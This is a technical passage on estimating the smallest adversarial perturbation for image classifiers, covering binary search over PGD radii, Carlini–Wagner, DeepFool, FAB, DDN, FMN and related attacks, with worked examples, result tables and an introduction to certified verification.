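The achieved norm is often smaller than the radius. Suppose PGD starts at zero on the linear example and takes steps of one eighth of the radius. At a radius of 0.5, it moves each coordinate by 0.0625 per step and crosses the boundary on its second step, with an achieved norm of 0.125. Setting the upper end to the achieved norm instead of the radius saves two runs.

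The norm of the example found can also expose a miss, where PGD fails even though the ball contains an adversarial example. From $[0, 0.125]$, the search tests 0.0625 and 0.09375, where PGD fails because there is no example to find, and then 0.109375. If PGD misses an example there, the next run has a radius of 0.1171875 and succeeds on its seventh step, with a norm of about 0.1025. This norm is below 0.109375, so the failure at that radius must have been a miss. The lower end should then drop back to 0.09375, the largest failed radius below the new norm. Code that stores all the failed radii can make this correction automatically.

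Random starts weaken this remedy for the l-infinity norm. In an image with 3,072 coordinates, a start drawn uniformly from the ball almost always changes some coordinate by more than 99% of the radius. Unless the attack shrinks the perturbation afterwards, the achieved norm is then so close to the radius that it adds little information to the search.

If $x + \delta$ has a wrong label, $\delta$ is simple to shrink by binary search for a factor $t < 1$ at which $x + t\delta$ still has one. Both norms of $t\delta$ are $t$ times those of $\delta$, and every point on the line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ stays within the pixel box. Ten halvings locate a boundary crossing to within 1/1024 of the line's length, and each takes one forward pass. The label may change more than once along the line, so the crossing need not be the one nearest $x$, but the result is still a verified adversarial example.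 HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted label, also approaches the boundary by binary search, as Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* documentation describes.

In the linear example, shrinking $(-0.25, 0.25)$ immediately gives $t = 0.4$ and an l-infinity norm of 0.1, so the later miss at 0.125 would not affect the estimate. Shrinking works so well here because the perturbation already points in the best direction. Shrinking $(-0.25, 0.05)$, which also changes the label, gives $t \approx 0.74$ and a norm of 0.184, and PGD has to run again to find a better direction.

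The next run can also start from an earlier adversarial example, projected onto the smaller ball. Clipping $(-0.25, 0.25)$ at 0.125 gives $(-0.125, 0.125)$, which is adversarial before PGD takes a step. On a neural network, the clipped perturbation may no longer cause misclassification, but it can still be closer to a misclassified region than a random point. If every run starts this way, they may all explore the same part of the boundary while the nearest adversarial example lies elsewhere. Using the old example for one restart and random points for the others avoids this.

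Restarts reduce the chance of a miss at each radius. If one run misses 30% of the time, the chance of four successes in a row is 24%. With five independent restarts at each radius, that chance rises to 99%. These figures again assume independence, and restarts don't help on an input where every start fails.

The step size should shrink with the radius. A fixed step of 0.01 over 40 steps covers at most 0.4, too little to reach the edge of a ball of radius 0.5, while at a radius of 0.005 a single step is as long as the ball is wide. The universal-perturbation attack in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* sets the size of step $k$, out of $K$, to

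$$\alpha_k = \beta\varepsilon\, \frac{\gamma^k}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\gamma^j}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

The steps add up to $\beta\varepsilon$, so the attack can travel the same multiple of the radius at every stage of the search. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 makes the later steps shorter. The procedure reports the smallest successful perturbation from the entire search, which gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

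After the search, a few runs at radii below the bracket can test its lower end. In the trace with the miss, the lower end is 0.125. A retest at 90% of that, 0.1125, would succeed unless PGD missed again, and the search could then resume from $[0, 0.1125]$. A retest at 0.0625 would correctly fail and leave the miss undetected, so it makes sense to start just below the bracket and work downwards. The retests should use new random starts, and preferably a different loss, because the original settings may lead to the same miss.

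The doubling phase needs the same caution. If PGD misses an adversarial example at the starting radius, the pseudocode wrongly raises the lower end. If the lower end instead stays at zero until the first success, the next midpoint equals the last failed radius, so the search tests that radius again, which takes one extra run.

### The cost of a search

At two queries per PGD step, a search with 10 radii, 5 restarts per radius and 100 steps per restart takes up to

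$$10 \times 5 \times 100 \times 2 = 10{,}000$$

queries per input, or 10 million for 1,000 images. Runs needed to find the first success come on top of this.

The search usually takes fewer queries than this, because a successful run stops early and only a failure uses all five restarts. In the correct trace, the two failures would take 2,000 queries. If each success needed 20 steps, the four successes would add 160. Batching loses some of this benefit unless the code removes finished inputs, because the whole batch otherwise runs until its last input finishes. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack uses roughly 9,700 queries per surviving input, so ten failures would take about 97,000.

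*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* presents FAB as a way to measure a model's robustness across radii with less computation, since a minimum-norm attack doesn't have to restart for every radius. Binary search, however, lets evaluators use a fixed-budget attack they already trust without changing its loss or step rule.

With a fixed query budget, testing more radii leaves fewer queries for restarts. Seven halvings of $[0, 0.5]$ give a bracket slightly narrower than 1/255, or one 8-bit step. Further halvings add precision that the image format cannot represent, so the remaining queries are usually better used on restarts, which might find an adversarial example that earlier runs missed.

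### Searches in published work and software

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used PGD to find upper bounds on the l-infinity robustness radius for ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, to compare with certified bounds. As they describe it, the search starts from an initial guess, halves the radius after each successful attack, doubles it after each failure, and stops when the change falls below 0.00001.

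Taken literally, this rule brackets $r^*$ but never narrows the bracket. With $r^* = 0.1$ and a first guess of 0.5, the attack succeeds at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and fails at 0.0625. The rule then alternates between doubling the radius to 0.125 and halving it to 0.0625, so the change stays at 0.0625. Every radius it can test is the first guess multiplied or divided by a power of two, so the rule can locate $r^*$ only to within a factor of two.

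The rule as written does not switch to midpoints once there has been both a success and a failure. From $[0.0625, 0.125]$, 13 midpoint runs would reach the stated tolerance. Salman and colleagues call the procedure a binary search and give a tolerance that the literal rule could never meet, so their code presumably made the switch and the description left it out. The tolerance is about 390 times smaller than one 8-bit step and far smaller than any likely error from PGD.

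The Foolbox library built the search into its attacks. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) argue in *Foolbox* that the smallest adversarial perturbation is the most comparable measure of robustness, and the library's attacks tuned their own settings to find it. In an earlier version of the library, the iterative gradient attacks searched over the radius and step size together, keeping their ratio constant. The user's values were only the starting point for the search, which took 20 steps by default.

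Foolbox's default PGD attack in that version uses a radius of 0.3, a step of 0.01 and 40 iterations. The ratio of step to radius stays constant during the search, so each run can travel 1.33 times its radius. That is far enough for a run that starts at the centre of the ball, but a run that starts at a random point may need to travel almost two radii. The random-start variant of the attack has the same defaults, so a careful user would increase the number of iterations. Twenty search steps of 40 iterations take at most 1,600 queries, without restarts.

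These attacks use the mean squared difference as their default distance, even in the l-infinity version. Anyone who wants the smallest l-infinity perturbation should set the distance to l-infinity.

In later documentation, Foolbox still scales the step size with the radius, using a default of $0.025\varepsilon$ for l2 PGD, but that attack has no binary-search option. Users who want to search for the smallest radius at which it succeeds have to write the outer loop themselves.

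### A claimed guarantee from halving the step

Goyal and Chaudhari (2026), in *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack*, also base an attack on binary search, but halve the step size instead of searching over the radius. The attack takes a sign step of size $s$, then one of $s/2$, then $s/4$ and so on, whether or not the label has changed. They say that binary search is guaranteed to end near the global optimum of a concave or convex function, and near at least a local optimum of any other function.

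In one dimension, the argument works for a concave loss whose maximum lies within $2s$ of the start. The gradient is positive to the left of the maximum and negative to the right, so each step moves towards the maximum, and the remaining steps together are long enough to reach it. For the earlier coordinate, whose loss peaks at 0.025, fixed steps of 0.02 cycled without success, but halving the step each time gives 0.02, 0.03 and then 0.025, where the label is wrong.

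For other functions the guarantee fails, even with one coordinate. Suppose the loss rises to a peak at 0.03, falls until 0.08 and then rises steadily until 0.5, and the label is wrong only between 0.02 and 0.04 and above 0.4. With a first step of 0.1, the attack lands at 0.1, where the gradient is positive, so it continues to 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, approaching 0.2. The loss has no local maximum near 0.2, and the attack never tests a point with a wrong label.

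With a first step of 0.05, the same attack lands on the falling side of the peak, reverses direction and succeeds at 0.025. The smaller first step succeeds where the larger one fails, just as PGD can succeed at a smaller radius and fail at a larger one. Halving is reliable only when the condition it tests changes once. This holds for the existence of an adversarial example as the radius grows, but not necessarily for PGD's success or the sign of a non-concave function's gradient.

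Repeating the attack doesn't help in this case. Goyal and Chaudhari run it over several rounds, but each round begins at the original image with the same first step, so on a deterministic network every round follows the same path.

Their experiments don't support the guarantee either. On 1,000 ImageNet images attacked with gradients from Inception v3, their method reduced that network's accuracy to 0.9%, compared with 2.5% for the basic iterative method and 35.6% for FGSM. They give no radius or step size for any method, and their update has no projection, so the perturbation can grow to almost twice the first step. They acknowledge that some altered images look different from the originals. Larger perturbations could account for the higher success rate, so the comparison doesn't show that halving the step finds smaller perturbations or better optima.

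## Attacks that adjust the radius within one run

Binary search runs a full PGD attack at each radius, and a failed run only raises the lower end of the search interval. Several attacks instead update one perturbation throughout a single run and adjust the radius after each gradient. They usually reach the decision boundary early, then use their remaining queries near it to look for a smaller adversarial perturbation.

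Most of these attacks address the shortcomings of an older attack, which uses repeated runs to search over a weight instead of a radius.

### Carlini and Wagner's search over a weight

Carlini and Wagner replaced the label constraint with a penalty. In its untargeted form, their l2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(-m(x+\delta),\, 0\big),$$

where $m$ is the margin. The penalty is zero once the label is wrong and otherwise grows with the gap between the logits. The weight $c$ sets the exchange rate between that gap and the squared length of the perturbation.

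The attack writes each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises $w$ instead of $\delta$, so it needs no projection onto the pixel box. This makes pixels near 0 or 1 move slowly. The same small change in $w_i$ moves a pixel at 0.98 about a thirteenth as far as a pixel at 0.5.

The linear classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 + 1.2$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$ shows what the weight does. A perturbation of length $s$ in the best direction, $(-0.6, 0.8)$, leaves a score of $0.7 - 5s$, so the attack minimises

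$$s^2 + c\,\max(0.7 - 5s,\, 0).$$

The minimum is at $s = 2.5c$ when $2.5c$ is below 0.14, and at $s = 0.14$ for larger $c$. Weights $c$ below 0.056 therefore leave the label unchanged, and weights of 0.056 or more give the exact l2 distance. The binary search looks for this threshold. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper on a library of attacks, describes it as the smallest $c$ whose minimiser is misclassified.

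The threshold depends on the scale of the logits, so it is not a distance. If both logits were 1,000 times larger, the threshold would fall to 0.000056, but the robustness radius would still be 0.14. The width of the bracket around $c$ therefore does not measure how precisely the attack has located $r^*$, and a failure at one weight does not rule out any radius, even provisionally. The estimate of $r^*$ is the norm of the shortest adversarial perturbation found at any weight.

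The search over weights is useful because every large weight gives the right answer here only if the minimiser is exact. With $c = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step of plain gradient descent produces a perturbation of length 0.5. The norm term then shrinks the perturbation by a fifth per step until it reaches 0.131, where the label is correct again and the penalty increases the length to 0.605. The shortest successful perturbation in that first cycle has length 0.164, which is 17% too long. With $c = 0.06$, the same procedure approaches the boundary in smaller steps and crosses it at 0.142 on step 13. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, but a badly chosen weight still wastes steps.

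The best weight also varies from image to image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best weight for individual MNIST images ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a 65,536-fold difference. Adversarially trained models often needed larger weights. The standard settings allow nine weights with up to 10,000 iterations each. Fixing the weight $c$ makes the attack faster, as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes, but it makes the perturbations longer, sometimes much longer.

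### DeepFool's steps to a linearised boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs neither a weight nor a radius. At each step it treats the network as linear and uses the distance formula for a linear classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the l2 version. At the current point $x_k$, the attack computes for every rival class $i$ the estimated distance

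$$\frac{|z_i(x_k) - z_y(x_k)|}{\|\nabla z_i(x_k) - \nabla z_y(x_k)\|_2},$$

and picks the class with the smallest. With $w_k$ for that class's difference of gradients, the step is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{|z_i(x_k) - z_y(x_k)|}{\|w_k\|_2^2}\, w_k.$$

The attack stops as soon as the label changes. On the linear example, $w_k = (-3, 4)$ and the first step is $0.7/25$ times that vector, or $(-0.084, 0.112)$, which is the exact answer. A network's boundary is curved, so the attack usually needs several steps.

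Each DeepFool step is the shortest path from the current point to the estimated boundary, but the sum of the steps may not be the shortest path from $x$ to the boundary, because the update does not use the original input after the first step. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly classes DeepFool as a heuristic that does not guarantee minimum distortion on a neural network.

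### FAB's pull towards the original input

Croce and Hein designed FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, to correct this. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, they keep DeepFool's linearised boundary but project two points onto it, the current point $x_k$ and the original $x$. Let $H(u)$ be the point nearest to $u$ that lies on the linearised boundary and inside the pixel box. The next point is a mixture:

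$$x_{k+1} = (1-a)\,H(x_k) + a\,H(x), \qquad a = \min\Big(\frac{d_k}{d_k + d_0},\, a_{\max}\Big).$$

Here $d_k$ and $d_0$ are the distances that the two projections cover. When $x_k$ is close to the boundary, $a$ is small and the attack gives most of the weight to the projection of $x_k$, because the linearisation is accurate only near the point where the attack computed it. Croce and Hein capped $a$ at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

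Suppose an attack on the linear example has reached $x_k = (0.5, 0.6)$. DeepFool's next step would end at $(0.464, 0.648)$, which is on the boundary and 0.152 from the original input. The original's projection onto the boundary is $(0.416, 0.612)$, which is 0.14 away. Since $d_k = 0.06$ and $d_0 = 0.14$, the formula gives $a = 0.3$, which the cap reduces to 0.1. The mixture is $(0.459, 0.644)$, which is still on the boundary but 0.150 from the original, a small gain that recurs at every iteration.

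FAB's projection also includes the pixel box as a constraint, whereas DeepFool projects onto the plane and then clips. At $x = (0.02, 0.1)$, where $x_1$ can fall by only 0.02, DeepFool's l-infinity step of $(-0.123, 0.123)$ becomes $(-0.02, 0.123)$ after clipping and leaves a score of 0.31. FAB's step is $(-0.02, 0.2)$, which reaches the boundary at once. FAB computes the projection with a method that Hein and Andriushchenko had developed, which takes about as long as sorting the coordinates. If the plane doesn't pass through the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box nearest to the plane.

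Three additions complete the algorithm:

- FAB lengthens both projections slightly, by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so that the point crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it.
- After each success it multiplies the perturbation by 0.9 and carries on from there.
- At the end it spends three forward passes on the line between $x$ and the best adversarial example, using the logits at both ends to estimate where the label changes.

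Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so it needs 1.5 times as much computation as a PGD step. The untargeted version also needs gradients for every class, which is slow with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For such datasets, Croce and Hein propose fixing one rival class per run.

FAB's distance estimate is a ratio of a logit gap to its gradient, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the estimate. This invariance helped on a CIFAR-10 network that kept 90.2% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Dividing the logits by a million and taking larger steps reduced accuracy under PGD to 2.5%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3% without either adjustment.

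The original experiments compared mean l2 norms over the images that each attack managed to misclassify:

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained against l-infinity attacks | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity attacks | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

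DeepFool's perturbations were 13% to 342% longer than FAB's. The Carlini–Wagner attack, run with 40 weights and 10,000 iterations per weight, nearly matched FAB except on the second network.

FAB's advantage over PGD depended on the norm. With 100 restarts each, the average robust accuracy across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for l2 was 35.6% under FAB and 44.9% under PGD. For l1, it was 29.5% under FAB and 49.5% under PGD. Part of each gap came from the MNIST network trained against l-infinity attacks, but FAB still led when Croce and Hein excluded that network.

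For l-infinity, FAB and PGD were nearly equal in strength on average, and FAB's advantage was mainly speed. With 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 12,093 seconds, while PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five radii. Reusing PGD's successes at smaller radii would have narrowed this gap. With ten restarts, FAB took 1,209 seconds, and average robust accuracy across both datasets was 46.2%, compared with 46.1% for PGD with 100 restarts. But FAB did much worse than PGD in l-infinity attacks on the MNIST network trained to resist them. At a radius of 0.325, the network's accuracy was 81.3% after 100 restarts of FAB but 64.7% under PGD, so FAB overestimated the smallest adversarial perturbation for many of those images.

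### DDN's fixed factor

Rony and colleagues took a different route and made the radius itself part of the iteration. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), takes an ordinary gradient step and then sets the length of the perturbation separately. With $g$ for the gradient of the cross-entropy at $x + \delta_{k-1}$, one iteration is

$$\begin{aligned}
u &= \delta_{k-1} + \alpha_k\, g/\|g\|_2, \\
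\varepsilon_k &= \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } x + \delta_{k-1} \text{ is misclassified,} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \\
\delta_k &= \mathrm{clip}\big(\varepsilon_k\, u/\|u\|_2\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The attack returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it finds. Unlike PGD, it rescales $u$ even when $u$ is inside the ball, so the perturbation has norm exactly $\varepsilon_k$ before the clip to the pixel box.

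Rony and colleagues start with a radius of 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.05. They chose this $\gamma$ so that 100 consecutive reductions could bring the radius down to the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one pixel altered by 1/255. The step size $\alpha_k$ falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

Near the boundary, the label typically alternates between wrong and right, so the radius alternately shrinks and grows. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$, a reduction of 0.25%, so the attack can settle on a radius more precisely than it could with 5% reductions alone. In the linear example, the radius takes about 40 iterations to fall from 1 to 0.142, and five more pairs bring it to about 0.1403, against a true value of 0.14. Most of the iterations are spent reducing the radius from its arbitrary starting value.

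The 2018 comparison used 1,000 test images per dataset and untargeted attacks. The table gives the median l2 norm, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, nine weights | 1.41 (54,007) | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.398 (21,309) |
| Carlini–Wagner, one fixed weight | 1.64 (100) | 0.162 (91) | 0.959 (48) |
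| DeepFool | 2.29 (98) | 0.150 (25) | 0.266 (41) |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.45 (100) | 0.133 (100) | 0.323 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.43 (1,000) | 0.132 (1,000) | 0.319 (1,000) |

With 100 gradients, DDN came within 3% of the full Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. Attacking the 1,000 ImageNet images took DDN less than ten minutes, while the full Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. The single-weight version of Carlini–Wagner did worse than DDN on all three datasets, even though Rony and colleagues tuned its weight and learning rate for each dataset and kept DDN's settings fixed.

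DeepFool has the lowest median on ImageNet, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. Rounding may partly explain the low median. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 8-bit values at every iteration. An l2 norm of 0.3 spread evenly over Inception v3's 268,203 input coordinates changes each by about 0.0006, less than a third of the smallest change that survives rounding, so DDN had to concentrate its changes on fewer coordinates. If the other attacks could use values between the 8-bit steps, they had an easier problem.

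### FMN's estimate of the boundary distance

DDN works only for l2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to other norms and replaced the arbitrary starting radius with an estimate. Their attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), uses the logit gap $L = -m$, which is positive while the label is correct. Let $b$ be the norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, including the current one. With $L$ and its gradient computed at $x + \delta_{k-1}$, the new radius is

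$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases}
\|\delta_{k-1}\| + L/\|\nabla L\|_* & \text{if the attack has not yet succeeded,} \\
(1+\gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if it has succeeded before but } L \ge 0 \text{ now,} \\
\min\big((1-\gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1},\; b\big) & \text{if } L < 0 \text{ now.}
\end{cases}$$

The first case is the linear distance formula again, with the dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ of the gradient: l1 for an l-infinity attack and l2 for an l2 attack. It takes the attack towards the boundary in a few steps. The other two cases resemble DDN's rule, except that the factor decays along a cosine curve over the $K$ iterations:

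$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac12(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\Big(1 + \cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\Big).$$

In the experiments it fell from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001, which makes the final oscillations tiny. The perturbation then takes a gradient step, followed by a projection onto the new ball and a clip to the pixel box:

$$\delta_k = \mathrm{clip}\Big(P_{\varepsilon_k}\big(\delta_{k-1} - \alpha_k \nabla L/\|\nabla L\|_2\big)\Big).$$

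In the linear example with the l-infinity norm, $\nabla L = (3, -4)$, its l1 norm is 7, and each step moves in the direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The table uses a step size of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.05$, both of which would barely change in the first few iterations of a long run.

| Iteration | Rule for the radius | $\varepsilon_k$ | $\delta_k$ | $L$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.7/7 | 0.1 | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0.2 |
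| 2 | 0.08 + 0.2/7 | 0.1086 | (−0.1086, 0.1086) | −0.06 |
| 3 | shrink by 5% | 0.1031 | (−0.1031, 0.1031) | −0.022 |
| 4 | shrink by 5% | 0.0980 | (−0.0980, 0.0980) | 0.014 |
| 5 | grow by 5% | 0.1029 | (−0.1029, 0.1029) | −0.020 |

The first radius is exact, but the step is too short to reach the corner of the square where the boundary lies. This also makes the second estimate slightly too large, since it adds the remaining distance to the larger of two unequal coordinates. After five gradients, the best perturbation is 2.9% larger than necessary. The binary search in the previous section needed six complete PGD runs to get within 1.6%.

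A longer first step would land exactly on the corner, where $L = 0$. FMN counts only a negative $L$ as a success, so in exact arithmetic it would keep estimating a remaining distance of zero and never move. On a network, curvature or rounding will usually make $L$ nonzero, and FAB's small extrapolation is designed to avoid the problem.

FMN divides the gradient by its l2 norm even in l-infinity attacks. To compensate, Pintor and colleagues used initial step sizes between 10 and 1,000 for these attacks. A step of length 10 over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image changes each by about 0.18 on average, several times the radii of interest. Clipping then sets most coordinates of the perturbation to plus or minus $\varepsilon_k$, so early in the run the result is close to a sign step.

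They compared FMN with earlier attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, allowing at least 1,000 forward passes for each run. (An FMN run of 1,000 steps is about 2,000 queries once backward passes count.) One of the rivals, the Brendel–Bethge attack, starts from a misclassified point and follows the boundary towards the original. The results below are for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. Each cell gives the median norm, followed in brackets by the number of forward passes that the attack needed to come within 10% of its own final value:

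| Attack | CIFAR-10, l2 | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | MNIST, l2 | MNIST, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 (67) | – | 4.22 (799) | – |
| FAB | 0.66 (18) | 0.033 (50) | 1.36 (60) | 0.337 (50) |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.63 (22) | 0.032 (20) | 1.34 (24) | 0.330 (17) |
| DDN | 0.64 (13) | – | 1.71 (136) | – |
| FMN | 0.61 (28) | 0.032 (22) | 1.23 (94) | 0.339 (10) |

FMN found the smallest l2 perturbations on both networks but had no clear lead for l-infinity. The figures in brackets look better for an attack that settles early, even on a poor answer, so they are useful only alongside the medians. The medians come from the best of 10 to 16 runs per image, with different settings or starting points, and a single run would do worse. DDN and FMN depended much less on tuning than the other attacks. When Pintor and colleagues fixed one configuration for the whole dataset, the CIFAR-10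 l2 medians were 0.66 for DDN and 0.67 for FMN, but 0.77 for FAB and 0.86 for the other two.

They also compared FMN with PGD at fixed radii on ImageNet, giving each attack 1,000 queries. On a ResNet-18 at an l2 radius of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%, although only PGD was given the radius in advance. For l-infinity, FMN's success rate was 4.2 percentage points higher on the ResNet-18 and the same as PGD's on a VGG-16. They tuned PGD's step size but did not test Auto-PGD or use a targeted loss. The results therefore show that an attack can adapt its radius without becoming weaker, but don't establish that FMN beats the best fixed-budget methods.

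### Auto-PGD with a moving radius

Auto-PGD was well suited to the same change because it sets its step size automatically. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) presented such a version, called APGDmin. It covers the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms and takes its initial radius from the linear distance estimate, as FMN does. The radius shrinks towards the norm of the best perturbation so far after a success and expands after a failure, at a rate that again decays along a cosine curve.

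APGDmin changes two of Auto-PGD's rules because the radius varies during the run. Auto-PGD's step size starts at twice the radius, so APGDmin multiplies the step size by $\varepsilon_{k+1}/\varepsilon_k$ whenever the radius changes. For example, reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.095 would reduce a step size of 0.2 to 0.19. At a checkpoint, APGDmin halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example, whereas Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss, which could be a needlessly large perturbation in a minimum-norm search.

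A moving radius may cause Auto-PGD to halve its step size unnecessarily. Auto-PGD halves the step when too few recent steps have raised the loss, on the assumption that the steps are too long, but the loss can also fall because the ball has shrunk. Scionis and colleagues don't isolate the effect of their changes, and they evaluate APGDmin only as part of attack ensembles. In those ensembles it takes most of the l-infinity budget, which is indirect evidence that it finds examples other attacks miss.

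### Updating the weight during the run

An attack can also adjust Carlini and Wagner's weight $c$ as it runs, treating it as a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the label constraint. The multiplier grows while the label is correct and falls once the label is wrong, so one run can replace the outer search over $c$.

For the linear example, the perturbation that minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda(0.7 + w^\top\delta)$, with $w = (3, -4)$, has length $2.5\lambda$ and leaves a score of $0.7 - 12.5\lambda$. Suppose the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises by 0.04 times the remaining score after each minimisation. It then takes the values 0.028, 0.042 and 0.049, halving its distance to 0.056 each time, while the perturbation's length takes the values 0.07, 0.105 and 0.1225, approaching 0.14. The limits 0.056 and 0.14 are the threshold weight and the l2 distance from before, reached here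 without a binary search. An attack on a network updates the perturbation and the multiplier together, without solving each minimisation exactly.

*PDPGD* (2021), short for Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent, belongs to this family. It searches jointly over the perturbation and the multiplier, hence "primal-dual", and reduces the norm with proximal steps. A proximal step for a norm replaces $v$ with the $\delta$ that minimises $t\|\delta\| + \tfrac12\|\delta - v\|_2^2$. For l2, it shortens the vector by $t$. For l-infinity, it clips the largest coordinates to a common level, chosen so that the total amount removed is $t$. With $t = 0.07$, the vector $(0.03, -0.04, 0.12)$ becomes $(0.03, -0.04, 0.05)$, as it would if projected onto an l-infinity ball of radius 0.05. Unlike in a projection, the radius is not set in advance but follows from $t$.

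The augmented Lagrangian method adds a further penalty on violations of the constraint and adjusts its strength as well. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the standard form, which minimises almost to convergence before each update of the multiplier, was too slow to compete with existing attacks. The paper's version, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multipliers at every iteration and smooths the multipliers with a moving average, so one misleading gradient has less effect.

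ALMA needs no projection onto a ball, so it can minimise distances other than l1 and l2, including CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference, and the image-similarity measures SSIM and LPIPS. DDN and FMN must project onto the set of perturbations below a given size, and there is no simple formula for doing this with such distances.

### Local gradients and upper bounds

All of these attacks choose each step using gradients at the points they have visited, so they can miss the nearest decision boundary. Suppose a single coordinate can move either way. To the right, the logit gap falls steadily and reaches zero at 0.3. To the left, it first rises a little and then drops to zero at −0.1. An attack that starts at the original input moves right, finds the boundary at 0.3 and refines that answer. Reducing the radius pushes it back to the correctly classified side of the same boundary, where the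 gradient again points right. The attack therefore returns about 0.3, although the robustness radius is 0.1.

Random restarts can help FAB, which draws later starting points at half the norm of its best perturbation. Here that is 0.15 to either side, and a run from −0.15 would reach the nearer boundary. In an image with thousands of coordinates, a random direction is far less likely to lead there. PGD within a binary search can draw new random starts at every radius, whereas a single adaptive run keeps improving the first crossing it found, so some of the queries it saves should go into restarts.

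Poor gradients also distort the linear distance estimate. If the gradient at the original input is 100 times smaller than the typical slope on the way to the boundary, FMN's first radius is about 100 times too large. The attack can recover, because its first success resets the radius to the norm it achieved, but the direction may still be poor. Pintor and colleagues suspect noisy gradients and flat regions around the inputs in the cases where FMN did worse than other attacks. One such case was an MNIST network trained to be provably robust. The median l2 norm of the perturbations was 0.79 for DDN, 0.94 for FMN, 1.61 for Brendel–Bethge and 2.97 for FAB, even after tuning for each image. Someone who ran only FAB would have overestimated the median distance by a factor of at least 3.7.

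The attack with the lowest median perturbation norm may not find the smallest perturbation for every image. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Rony and colleagues found a median of 1.90 with DDN, 2.11 with Carlini–Wagner and 5.29 with DeepFool. Taking the smallest of the three perturbations for each image lowered the median to 1.83, so at least one of the other attacks found a smaller perturbation than DDN on some images.

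Like repeated PGD, these attacks give only an upper bound on $r^*$. When FMN increases its radius after a failure, it has tried only one perturbation at the old radius, which is much weaker evidence than a full PGD run with restarts. The smallest radii in its oscillations therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a closer adversarial example exists.

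## Checking the estimates against exact and certified distances

To find out how far an attack's upper bound is from the robustness radius $r^*$, an evaluator also needs a lower bound. A *certificate* provides one by proving that no adversarial example exists within some radius. If an attack finds an adversarial perturbation of norm 0.12 and a certificate rules out any of norm up to 0.08, $r^*$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12.

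A verifier is a program that produces certificates. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier returns, for any radius, either an adversarial example within it or a proof that none exists. An *incomplete* verifier is faster because it analyses a simplified version of the network, but it may fail to certify a radius even when no adversarial example lies within it.

### How a verifier decides

Most complete verifiers handle networks made of linear layers and *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which turn an input $z$ into $\max(z, 0)$. A ReLU is "off" when $z$ is negative and "on" when it is positive, and it is linear in each state. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the whole network linear, and linear programming can then find the smallest logit gap exactly.

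The previous section described a single coordinate on which a gradient attack returns 0.3, although $r^*$ is 0.1. One ReLU is enough to produce that behaviour:

$$L(\delta) = 0.3 - \delta - 5\max(-0.02 - \delta,\, 0).$$

The gap $L$ reaches zero at 0.3 on the right and at −0.1 on the left.

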